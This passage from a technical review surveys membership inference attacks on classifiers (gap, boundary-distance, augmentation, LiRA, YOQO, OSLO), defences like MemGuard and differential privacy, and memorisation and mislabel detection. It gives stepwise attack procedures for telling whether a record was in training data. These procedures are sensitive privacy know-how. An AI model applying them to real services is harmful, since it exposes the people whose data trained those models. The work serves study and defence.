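| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2% | 57.8% | 55.7% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% |
| Locations visited | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% |
| Census income (Adult) | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |

On CIFAR-100, boundary distance did almost exactly as well as confidence scores. The augmentation attack reached 84.6%, only slightly better than the gap attack. A combined attack, which measures the boundary distance of shifted copies as well as the original, reached 89.2%. Probabilities contain at least as much information as labels, because they also reveal the label, but the confidence attack used a single query while the combined attack used thousands. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect that a confidence attack that also queried altered copies would do about as well as the combined attack, though they did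 not test one.

On the Adult dataset, where the model predicts from census records whether a person has a high income, random noise did not improve the gap attack's accuracy. Confidence scores improved it by only 1.2 percentage points, so there was little further information for any attack to recover. On the purchase data, by contrast, noise raised accuracy by 20 points, roughly as much as confidence scores did.

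In the CIFAR-10 model that Li and Zhang trained on 100 images, the mean boundary distance was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. Part of this tenfold difference comes from misclassified images, which count as having zero distance. If the model classified all its training images correctly, the gap attack's AUC of 0.815 implies that it misclassified about 63% of non-members. The non-members it classified correctly would then have a mean distance of about 0.3, still well below that of members.

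The attacks differ greatly in the number of queries they need:

- Rotations take 3 queries per candidate, and shifts of one or two pixels take 5 or 9.
- With fewer than 300 queries, random noise was the most accurate of the label-only attacks on CIFAR-10.
- With about 2,500 queries, boundary distance matched both the confidence attack and an idealised attack that could see inside the model.
- With about 12,500 queries, the combined attack was the most accurate of all.

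On one commercial service, 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. Li and Zhang likewise found that accuracy stopped improving after about 2,500 queries. They also report an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 after 131 queries, barely above the 0.815 that the gap attack achieves on the same model with one query.

A provider could limit the number of queries, but both groups doubt that this would be a good defence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that an attacker can open several accounts. Chen and colleagues mention that a provider could instead treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. This might catch a HopSkipJump search, but not a transfer attack, whose queries are ordinary images. Later attacks also need far fewer queries. *Res-MIA* cites one, You Only Query Once, that relies on a single carefully crafted query.

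### Small models and easy non-members

All of these results come from models that were unusually easy to attack. A gap attack with 83.5% accuracy means that training accuracy was 67 percentage points higher than test accuracy, so the CIFAR-100 model got about two thirds of new images wrong. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on between 100 and 10,000 images and found that every attack became less accurate as the training set grew. They chose these conditions because earlier researchers had used them, and because they wanted to compare labels with confidence scores where membership inference was already known to work. They left larger training sets to future work.

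Rezaei and Liu criticise published attacks on models whose training accuracy exceeded their test accuracy by more than 35, 50 or even 80 points. They argue that such models have no practical use. Their own confidence-based attacks on better CIFAR-10 networks were 54% to 56% accurate.

Xu adds that an evaluation with equal numbers of members and non-members makes the boundary attacks look stronger than they are. A misclassified example has a distance of zero, so the attack labels it a non-member without any search, as the gap attack would. The more a model overfits, the more of these easy non-members there are. On CIFAR-100, the gap attack made errors on 16.5% of the candidates and boundary distance on 12.0%. Boundary distance was therefore 88% accurate, but its thousands of queries per image removed only about a quarter of the gap attack's errors.

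Xu proposed testing attacks only on examples the model classifies correctly, which reduces the gap attack to 50% accuracy. Most earlier label-only attacks were poor at separating members from non-members on this test, because many non-members are also far from the decision boundary. Carlini and colleagues had already found that most earlier membership attacks, whatever outputs they used, do poorly at low false-positive rates.

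Even so, the experiments showed that an attacker does not need scores. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), which studies language models, credits the early work with this result but notes that it covered only traditional classifiers. Boundary distance is also still a standard comparison. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* uses a newer version of it to represent an attacker who sees only labels.

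### Why MemGuard and similar defences failed

MemGuard fails against both these attacks and the gap attack because it never changes a predicted label, even for the noisy, shifted and boundary images that a label-only attacker submits. Jia and colleagues imposed this rule to keep the service useful, since even a 1% loss of label accuracy may be unacceptable in finance or healthcare.

Both groups confirmed the failure. Li and Zhang measured the following AUCs on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 1,500 images.

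| Attack | Without MemGuard | With MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.866 | 0.515 |
| Gap attack | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Transfer attack | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Boundary distance | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues let MemGuard change the probabilities in any way that preserved the label, which was more freedom than its designers had given it. On the purchase data, this reduced the confidence attack from 86.1% to 50.0% and left the noise attack at 87.4%.

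They call this approach confidence masking, because it hides the evidence of membership in the scores but leaves it in the model. They think the original evaluation missed the problem because its attackers had tuned their methods on shadow models without MemGuard, and so looked for the high confidence that MemGuard disguises. Even the attackers who had adapted to MemGuard still relied on the altered probabilities, and it works better to ignore these altogether.

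Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest a simple check for future defences. If an attack on confidence scores does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably masking confidence. Anyone with the scores can read off the predicted label and run the gap attack, so a well-chosen attack on them should do at least as well. By the same reasoning, they expect label-only attacks to work against services that round their probabilities or return only the highest few, and against prediction purification, which passes the scores through a second network.

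Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed in 2018, is a partial exception. Unlike MemGuard, it changes the model itself: the developer trains the model alongside a membership classifier and penalises the model whenever the classifier succeeds. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found a setting that held the confidence attack to within 3 percentage points of chance. Label-only attacks still did significantly better than the confidence attack, because the gap between training and test accuracy had barely narrowed. The defence kept label-only attacks within 3 points of the gap attack, but when it was strong enough to protect against them, it reduced test accuracy more than other defences did.

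### When augmented training data increases leakage

These attacks work better on models that overfit, so one defence is to reduce overfitting, commonly with data augmentation. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on 2,500 images and shifted copies of each. With shifts of 5 pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed. As expected, the confidence and boundary-distance attacks became less accurate.

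However, the augmentation attack became more accurate. It did better against this model than the confidence attack had done against the model trained without augmentation. This is probably because the model had trained on the shifted copies of members and learned to label all of them correctly, but had not trained on the shifted copies of non-members and got more of them wrong. Querying these copies measures overfitting on the enlarged training set, which the usual comparison of training and test accuracy does not show.

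The attack worked best when the attacker used the same size of shift as the developer. Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue that this size is not hard to guess, because developers tend to use standard settings for a given type of image. To show the greatest possible leakage, they trained on every shifted copy in every pass through the data, whereas developers normally pick copies at random. In a second experiment they used random flips, shifts and cut-outs, with a training method that reaches 96% test accuracy when it has enough data. The augmentation attack, this time using 1,000 random copies per candidate, matched or beat the confidence attack.

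Li and Zhang also found that data augmentation reduced overfitting but not leakage. More recently, however, Rahmani and colleagues found that combining several kinds of augmentation cut the share of members found by about a hundredfold. The small training sets in the earlier experiments and the choice of attack may each explain part of the difference. The safest conclusion for a developer is that augmentation can help, but a test that queries only the original images may overstate how much.

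### Differential privacy and strong regularisation

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared several other ways of limiting overfitting on CIFAR-10 models with 2,500 training images. Even the gap attack was at least 60% accurate against most of them, but two consistently reduced membership inference.

One was strong L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the model's weights. A heavy enough penalty keeps the weights too small for the model to fit individual examples. The other was differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Changing one example can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most about e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. To achieve this, the developer caps each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise to the step.

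Both methods change the model itself, so they protect against attacks that use labels as well as those that use scores. But both also made the models underfit, so they missed patterns that would have helped on new images. With differential privacy, the models matched the test accuracy of undefended ones only when ε was above 100. At that level the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than 10^43. This guarantees almost no protection, so developers have to measure any protection that remains.

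Li and Zhang's results were similar. Strong differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation reduced leakage but also significantly reduced accuracy. They found the same for strong L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and which Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not single out.

Protecting membership reduced accuracy less when the developer could start from a model trained on other data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then adapted it to the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. When they retrained only its last layer, no attack did better than the gap attack. Retraining the whole network gave higher test accuracy but leaked more about membership. Combining transfer learning with differential privacy gave the best compromise, reducing leakage with only a small loss of accuracy. This does not protect the data used to train the original network,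 so it suits cases where that data is public.

### The test on outliers

A defence that works on average may still leave a few unusual people exposed. To check, Choquette-Choo and colleagues repeated their attacks on outliers only. They passed each candidate image through a shadow model and took the values from the layer just before the output, which summarise the image's features. Two images counted as neighbours if their summaries were similar enough, and an image with fewer than 10 neighbours was an outlier. They set the similarity cut-off so that 2% of the candidates were outliers.

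An attacker can do all of this before querying the target, and then concentrate on the most vulnerable records. Against most defences, the attacks were more precise on outliers than on the candidates as a whole. The exceptions were again strong L2 regularisation and differential privacy, which protected outliers too. As in the earlier experiments, boundary distance did about as well on outliers as confidence scores, so returning only labels gave these records no extra protection.

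## 2019 to 2022: measuring which training points a model memorised

The outlier test suggests that a few unusual records can be much more exposed than the average. To measure this for each record, researchers needed a definition of what it means for a model to memorise one example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed the memorisation score:

memorisation score = P(correct when trained with the example) − P(correct when trained without it).

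"Correct" here means the model gives the example its training label, even if that label is wrong. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data produce different models, which is why the score is a difference between probabilities. A score near 0 means the example's presence makes little difference to its predicted label, while a score near 1 means the model gives the example its training label only because it trained on it. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

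### The gap attack on a single example

The score needs only hard labels, because it depends only on whether each model gives the training label. It is also closely related to the gap attack, which flags an example as a member if the model classifies it correctly. Suppose a tester runs this attack on one example against many retrained models, some of which trained on it. The true positive rate is the first probability in the definition and the false positive rate is the second, so

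memorisation score = TPR − FPR of the gap attack on that example.

*Why Train More?* proves this and points out that the best possible attack must do at least as well, so the score is a lower bound on how much an example leaks. A photograph that every model labels correctly, with or without training on it, scores 0, but a model's confidence or the photograph's distance from the decision boundary may still reveal membership.

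Feldman also showed that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The scores therefore show how much each example contributes to that gap.

Suppose a developer trains 20 models on a set of animal photographs that includes one of a hairless cat, and 20 more on the same set without that photograph. Of the models trained on the photograph, 19 label it "cat", compared with 5 of the others.

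score = 19/20 − 5/20 = 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70

If half of the models trained on the hairless cat photograph, the gap attack correctly guesses whether a model did so about 85% of the time. For an ordinary tabby that 20 of the models trained on it and 19 of the others label correctly, the score is only 0.05 and the attack is right 52.5% of the time. A high score doesn't guarantee a confident identification, since the false positive rate for the hairless cat is still 25%. With 40 models, the standard error of its score is about 0.11, so the true score could plausibly be between 0.5 and 0.9.

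### Estimating the score for a whole training set

Repeating this for each of 50,000 training examples would mean training a million models. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) introduced a method that needs much less computation.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing 70% of the examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each example, separate the models that trained on it from those that did not.
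4. Calculate the share of each group that gives the example its training label, and subtract the second share from the first.

The method saves computation by using every model to score every example. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 were trained on any given example and 1,200 were not, which keeps the standard error of each score below 0.02.

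The result differs slightly from Feldman's score because the rest of the training set also varies. Suppose the set contains two almost identical photographs. Leaving out only one changes little, so its exact score is near 0. But about 30% of the subsets that lack the first photograph also lack the second, so the estimate is higher. Fifty backdoored points with the same trigger would still score close to 0, because nearly every subset contains some of them.

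Feldman and Zhang also tried training a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. This method found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already learned from every example, so leaving one out when retraining the last layer did not remove its influence. A defender who wants to know how a model would behave without a suspect point therefore has to keep that point out of all of the training.

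*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score measures generalisation, or whether a model can work out an example's label from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang largely accept this premise. Networks usually fit nearly all their training examples, so the first probability is close to 1 and the score is roughly 1 minus the second. The 2026 paper instead measures how well a network learns random labels, which no pattern in the data can predict. That may be a better way to study a network's capacity to memorise, but a defender looking for unusual points in a particular training set wants to know whether the other data support a label.

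### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman argues that an accurate model may need to memorise training points. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The cat class, for instance, contains tabbies seen from the front, black cats asleep and hairless cats. Many real datasets have a long tail, meaning a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare.

In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If the model cannot infer the label of such an example from the others, it can get the label right only by memorising it. If the subpopulation makes up about 1 in n of all images, memorising its one example improves expected accuracy by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, the model will probably never see another, and memorising is useless. A learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from one example, so it must memorise in both to get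 the benefit in the first.

Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to do so. In a simplified model with correct labels,

extra test error ≥ τ × (expected number of single examples that the model fails to fit).

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the training set. If α is a subpopulation's frequency, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

because the chance of appearing exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Feldman calculated this for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples would be the only one of their kind, and a model that did not fit them would lose about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

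Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing memorised examples from the training data. On ImageNet, about 32% of examples had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, whereas removing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6. As a group, the memorised examples therefore improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones did, even though some were mislabelled or unrecognisable.

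In a second, more convincing experiment, Feldman and Zhang measured how much each training example raised a model's accuracy on each test example, using the same subtraction as for the memorisation score. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image had a large effect on a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the dataset, reduced test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. For 774 of these test images, only one training image had a large effect.

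Part of this benefit may come from flaws in the benchmark. The strongest effects were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, mostly between images of similar-looking objects from different sources.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later tested the theory on language tasks rather than images, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. According to the survey, memorising may reduce accuracy if many labels are wrong.

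Strong regularisation and differential privacy worked best as defences against label-only attacks. Because both limit memorisation, the theory implies that they should reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training set.

### Ranking outliers by boundary distance

Training thousands of models is impractical for most developers. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compared five methods that need less computation and rank examples by how well their dataset represents them.

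| Measure | What the researchers did | An example is an outlier if |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | Searched for the smallest change that alters the predicted label | A small change is enough |
| Holdout retraining | Trained the model further on separate data | The model's output for it changes a lot |
| Ensemble agreement | Trained many models of different sizes | The models disagree about it |
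| Confidence | Averaged the models' highest probabilities | The average is low |
| Private training | Trained models with increasingly strong differential privacy | Only weakly private models classify it correctly |

They measured boundary distance with full access to the model, but a defender could estimate the same quantity from hard labels with HopSkipJump.

The five rankings were strongly correlated on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Ensemble agreement and confidence were the closest pair. On the three smaller datasets, boundary distance also closely matched holdout retraining, probably because both depend on how near an example is to the decision boundary. On ImageNet, boundary distance was closer to ensemble agreement and confidence. The rankings also matched human judgement to some extent. When people picked the worst of nine digits,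 25% of their choices were among the 10% of images with the smallest boundary distances.

The disagreements between measures were often more informative:

- Some "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST looked like dresses or shorts. The ensemble was confident about them, but they were close to the boundary and private models got them wrong. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot call these memorised exceptions, and they include wrong and ambiguous labels.
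- Handwritten 1s with serifs did well on the other measures, but private models got them wrong. They are a rare but legitimate way to write the digit.
- Ordinary 1s had very high confidence but small boundary distances. They are easy to recognise, but a few extra pixels can turn a 1 into another digit.

The last case is a problem when using boundary distance alone, because an example may be close to the boundary due to the shape of its class rather than anything odd about the example. Even among the 5,000 lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, only about 10% met the definition of a memorised exception.

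Membership attacks treat a large distance from the decision boundary as evidence that an example is a member, whereas here a small distance suggests that a training example is unusual. An attack that uses the same threshold for every example can therefore misclassify an unusual member as a non-member.

### Which membership attacks find memorised examples

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, confirmed this problem for attacks that use probabilities. They trained 128 models on random halves of CIFAR-100, ran seven attacks on ten of them, and compared the results with Feldman and Zhang's published scores.

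| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Members it finds most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 75.6% | 0.08% | Low memorisation scores |
| Loss | 75.5% | 0.14% | Low memorisation scores |
| Modified entropy | 75.7% | 0.21% | Low memorisation scores |
| Shadow-model classifier | 76.5% | 0.32% | Low memorisation scores |
| Bayes-calibrated loss | 79.8% | 4.95% | High memorisation scores |
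| Difficulty-calibrated loss | 76.4% | 19.09% | High memorisation scores |
| Likelihood ratio | 80.3% | 25.71% | High memorisation scores |

The first four attacks apply the same rule to every example. The other three use per-example comparison, which accounts for how models not trained on the example behave on it. The two groups have similar accuracy, but per-example comparison finds far more members at a low false positive rate.

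Li, Li and colleagues explain that a model is often less confident about an atypical training example than about a typical new one. Tightening a global threshold therefore excludes the most memorised members first. They tested no label-only attacks, but if outliers lie close to the decision boundary, as Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found, a global threshold on boundary distance should have the same weakness.

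This is compatible with Choquette-Choo and colleagues' finding that label-only attacks were more precise on outliers. Models misclassify many outliers that they did not train on, so an attack wrongly flags fewer non-members as members. This raises its precision even if it also finds fewer members.

*Why Train More?* used memorisation scores to choose which examples to attack. The researchers added 1,000 photographs of house numbers to the 60,000 digits in MNIST and attacked the resulting models with the likelihood-ratio method. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 2% of all members and 51.5% of the house numbers. When they instead added only house numbers with memorisation scores above 0.8, the attack found all of them. A global loss threshold found fewer than 3% of these highly memorised photographs, so knowing which examples are vulnerable does not make a weak attack effective.

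Being unusual was not enough to make an example vulnerable. Standard measures of how far an image lies outside the main data had at most a moderate correlation with vulnerability, and memorisation scores predicted it better. Attacks on highly memorised examples also required fewer shadow models, and in some settings 5 worked as well as 2,000. This saving is partly hypothetical, because the researchers first trained 2,000 models to estimate the memorisation scores. The datasets were also artificial mixtures, which makes the added images easier to single out than rare examples in an ordinary dataset.

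*Why Train More?* also warns against simply deleting the most memorised examples, because others that had low scores can then become highly memorised. Researchers call this the privacy onion effect.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Developers had been looking for wrong labels independently of this work, and their methods are much cheaper. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, watch how a model learns each example. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

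margin = logit of the training label − highest logit of any other class.

An example's area under the margin (AUM) is its average margin over all passes through the training data. If the training set labels a bird as a dog, that example pushes the model towards "dog" while the other birds push it towards "bird". The mislabelled example's margin stays low or negative for much of training, even if the model eventually learns the wrong label.

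To choose a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues deliberately mislabel some examples.

1. They move a random sample of the training set into a new class that does not really exist.
2. They train a network and record every example's AUM, stopping before the network has had time to memorise difficult examples.
3. They flag any other example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the fake class.
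4. They repeat the process with a different sample, so that they can also check the examples they moved the first time.

The method takes about as much computing as training one ordinary model. When many labels were wrong at random, its precision and recall (the share of wrong labels it found) were both at least 90%. On the original CIFAR-100, it flagged 13% of the images, and removing them reduced test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, it flagged fewer than 3%, and removing them made almost no difference.

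The method works poorly when labelling errors follow a pattern. If 40% of the birds are labelled "dog", the model partly learns that birds are dogs, and the wrong labels no longer stand out. When 40% of each CIFAR-10 class was relabelled as the next class, removing the flagged examples reduced test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. The best competing method reached 16.0%.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) also describes confident learning, which is closer to the memorisation score than AUM is. The developer divides the training set into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and uses it to predict the labels of that part. Every example then has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. This resembles the second term of the memorisation score, except that confident learning uses probabilities and needs only a few models.

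Other shortcuts need just one training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses an example's average loss during training as a proxy for its memorisation score. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses how quickly the model learns an example, or how sharply the loss curves around it. That paper mainly studies how to attack such scores, so they may be less reliable against an adversary than against honest mistakes. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), Chibane, George and colleagues found that mislabelled examples are easier to detect if the developer first adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

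*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to these signals once a model has learned its wrong labels. It used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with both human annotators' mistakes and artificial ones. In the version of CIFAR-10 with the most human mistakes, about 39.4% of labels were wrong. The model's prediction differed from the training label on 39.5% of examples after two passes through the data, but on only 0.6% after forty.

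So the hard labels of a finished model are almost useless for finding wrong training labels. Loss and self-influence (an estimate of how much an example affects its own prediction) also worked less well on those noisy human labels, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76. This qualifies results such as the finding in *f-INE* (2025) that self-influence is useful for detecting random wrong labels among handwritten digits.

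Confident learning still worked, because its predictions come from models that have not seen the example. Its average AUC was 0.969 over 11 sets of noisy labels. Li, Fan and colleagues' own method had an AUC of 0.958 without any further training. It identifies which of the model's weights an example would change and tests whether that pattern fits another class better than the training label. The method needs full access to the model, so a defender who has only hard labels has to retrain without the suspect examples or keep an early version of the model.

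### Wrong labels and rare correct ones

A high memorisation score means that a model is much more likely to predict an example's training label when trained on that example. The score does not measure whether the label is correct. If a dog mislabelled "cat" produces the same counts as the hairless cat, it also scores 0.70, and the defender cannot tell from the scores which label to correct.

Training more models would not help, because it would only measure the same 0.70 more precisely. For an example with nothing similar in the training set, a different score would not help either. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey, notes that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones are statistically indistinguishable during training. To tell which kind the example is, someone has to look at the photograph or find more like it.

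An ordinary dog with the wrong label is easier to identify. The training set contains many similar dogs, so models trained without this one will probably all label it "dog", whereas they may disagree about the hairless cat. The defender can see this difference in the predicted labels, but not in the memorisation score, which records only whether each prediction matches the training label.

AUM and the forgetting method of Maini and colleagues also use information that the score leaves out. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) cites both as ways to separate rare examples from mislabelled ones, and warns that an example with a high difficulty score may be one that the model must memorise. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* adds a second signal to entropy.

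These methods still have the most trouble with mistakes that people easily make. In CIFAR-100, Li, Fan and colleagues' method found 54% of the human errors that confused two unrelated kinds of object, but only 28% of those that confused two related ones.

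## 2022 to 2026: comparing each example with models that never saw it

Almost any cat classifier will label a photograph of an ordinary tabby "cat" with high confidence, even if it never trained on that photograph, and only a large change to the photograph alters the label. An attack with a global threshold will therefore tend to flag the photograph as a member whether or not it was in the training set. Per-example comparison avoids this mistake by measuring how models that never trained on the photograph behave on it, and flagging it only if the target model behaves differently.

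Carlini, Chien and colleagues made comparing each example with models that never saw it the leading approach for attacks that use probabilities. Their 2022 security conference paper also argued for judging attacks by TPR at low FPR, which then replaced accuracy and AUC as the usual measure. Their likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) did much better on this measure than earlier attacks. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks.

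### The likelihood-ratio attack

LiRA needs the target model's probabilities, but later label-only attacks use the same logic. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe LiRA as follows.

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the candidate in the training set and half without it. In the standard experiment there are 256 models, each trained on a random half of the data, so every example is a member of 128 of them.
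2. The attacker records the confidence p that each shadow model gives to the candidate's correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the candidate, and another to the values from models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker predicts "member".

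Suppose the target model gives the correct label a confidence of 0.9 for a hairless cat and 0.99 for a tabby, so φ is 2.2 and 4.6 respectively. For the hairless cat, φ averages −0.85 in models that did not train on it and 2.5 in models that did. For the tabby, the averages are 3.9 and 4.9. If φ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, the likelihood ratio is about 100 for the hairless cat and only 1.2 for the tabby, but a global threshold on confidence would flag the tabby first.

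Training models on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so the attack also has an offline version that uses only models that did not train on the candidate. The attacker calculates how often a non-member would have a value at least as high as the target's. In the example, this is about 0.1% for the hairless cat and 24% for the tabby.

Jebreel and Sánchez tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that labelled 93.6% of new images correctly. At an FPR of 0.1%, they found 10.3% of members with the full attack, 3.3% with the offline version and 0.1% with a global threshold, which is no better than random guessing. Yet the global threshold had a higher AUC than the offline attack (0.60 versus 0.56).

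According to Jebreel and colleagues, a 2019 attack corrected for how easy each example is by setting a separate threshold for it, and LiRA later improved on that attack by modelling the two distributions.

### Easy non-members are far from the boundary too

The attacks of 2020 assumed that members lie further from the decision boundary than non-members. This may be true on average, but an attacker who wants a low false positive rate picks the examples with the largest distances, and many of those are so easy to classify that they would be far from the boundary even if the model had never trained on them.

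*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) measured this on CIFAR-10. Even when the threshold of a HopSkipJump attack was so high that it flagged only 4.4% of candidates, 39% of those flagged were non-members. No threshold eliminated the non-members. *You Only Query Once* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) selected 100 members and 100 non-members from the images furthest from the boundary. Boundary distance distinguished the members from the non-members with 53% to 54% accuracy, depending on how the researchers measured distance.

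An attacker can instead use the fact that a given example, such as a photograph, tends to lie further from the decision boundary of a model that trained on it than from that of a model that did not. Three label-only attacks each exploit this difference in their own way.

### YOQO: one query from models trained with and without the point

Wu and colleagues' attack, YOQO, replaces the long search for the boundary with a single query. Training on an example usually moves the decision boundary slightly outwards around it. Models trained on the example therefore give its label to images between the old boundary and the new one, while models that never saw it give those images a different label. An attacker who finds an image in this strip, which Wu and colleagues call the improvement area, can test membership by checking which label the target model gives it.

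1. The attacker trains 16 shadow models without the candidate, for example the hairless cat.
2. The attacker adds the candidate to each of the 16 training sets and trains 16 more models.
3. For each model from the first group, the attacker notes which wrong class it considers most likely for the candidate. Suppose this is always "dog".
4. The attacker adjusts the pixels of an image by gradient descent, repeatedly making small changes that reduce the following quantity:

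   α × (loss for "dog" on the models without the candidate) + (loss for "cat" on the models with it).

Each loss is summed over 16 models, and α, which Wu and colleagues set to 2, controls the balance between the two groups.
5. The attacker queries the target once with the finished image and predicts "member" if the target labels it "cat".

The second step takes the most computation because the attacker has to repeat it for every new candidate. In the offline version, the attacker skips this step and replaces the second loss with a penalty for moving far from the original photograph. A model that trained on the photograph is more likely to label the altered image "cat" if it stays close to the original.

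On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 training images, Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 81.7% for YOQO and 79.2% for its offline version. The boundary attack reached 81.4% using more than 20,000 queries per candidate, and the gap attack reached 67.9%. On shopping histories, YOQO was less accurate than the boundary attack, at 68.3% against 74.2%. Its accuracy was between 61% and 65% on the images furthest from the boundary, so comparing models with and without the candidate helped but still left many errors.

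YOQO gives the attacker one label and no score, so there is no threshold to tighten afterwards. For this reason, Wu and colleagues did not report TPR at low FPR. They did find that a larger α raised precision and lowered the share of members found. An attacker can therefore make fewer false accusations by crafting the image with a larger α, but the experiments do not show whether this can bring the FPR as low as 0.1%.

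### OSLO: just enough change to fool a non-member

OSLO also uses one query, but the attacker never trains a model on the candidate. It works because a change designed to make one model misclassify an image often has the same effect on other models. The attacker changes the image just enough that models not trained on it misclassify it. If the target still labels the changed image correctly, it was probably trained on the original.

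1. The attacker trains several shadow models with different architectures on similar data that does not include the candidate. On CIFAR-100 there are 18. Three of them are source models, which the attacker uses to design the change, and the other 15 are validation models, which determine when to stop.
2. The attacker uses the source models' gradients to find small pixel changes that make the correct label less likely. At first no pixel may change by more than 1 brightness level out of 255, and the limit rises by one level at a time to at most 80.
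3. After each change, the attacker checks the confidence that the validation models give to the correct label, and stops as soon as it falls below a chosen value τ, such as 1%.
4. The attacker queries the target once with the altered image and predicts "member" if the label is still correct.

A tabby may need a change of 30 levels before the validation models stop labelling it "cat", while a hairless cat may need only 5, so the attacker uses a different size of change for each image. Lowering τ makes the changes larger and reduces false positives, which gives the attacker an adjustable cut-off that YOQO lacks.

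Peng and colleagues tested how much the validation models matter by comparing them with a fixed limit for every image. These are their results on CIFAR-10.

| When the attacker stops changing the image | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed limit of 8 brightness levels | 20.1% | 13% |
| At a fixed limit of 16 levels | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| At a fixed limit of 32 levels | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| When the validation models change their label | 61.0% | 30.8% |
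| When their confidence falls below 10% | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| When their confidence falls below 1% | 7.8% | 0.9% |
| When their confidence falls below 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

With a fixed limit, a larger change rules out members almost as fast as non-members, whereas validation models let the attacker reach a much lower false positive rate (FPR) by accepting some missed members.

The most striking result is on CIFAR-100, against a standard network, ResNet18. At an FPR of 0.1%, OSLO found 6.7% of members, while the best earlier label-only attack found 0.3%. However, Peng and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%. OSLO's advantage remains at an FPR of 1%, where the comparison is more dependable because it rests on ten false alarms. OSLO found 18.9% of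 members at that rate, and the other attacks found at most 2.7%.

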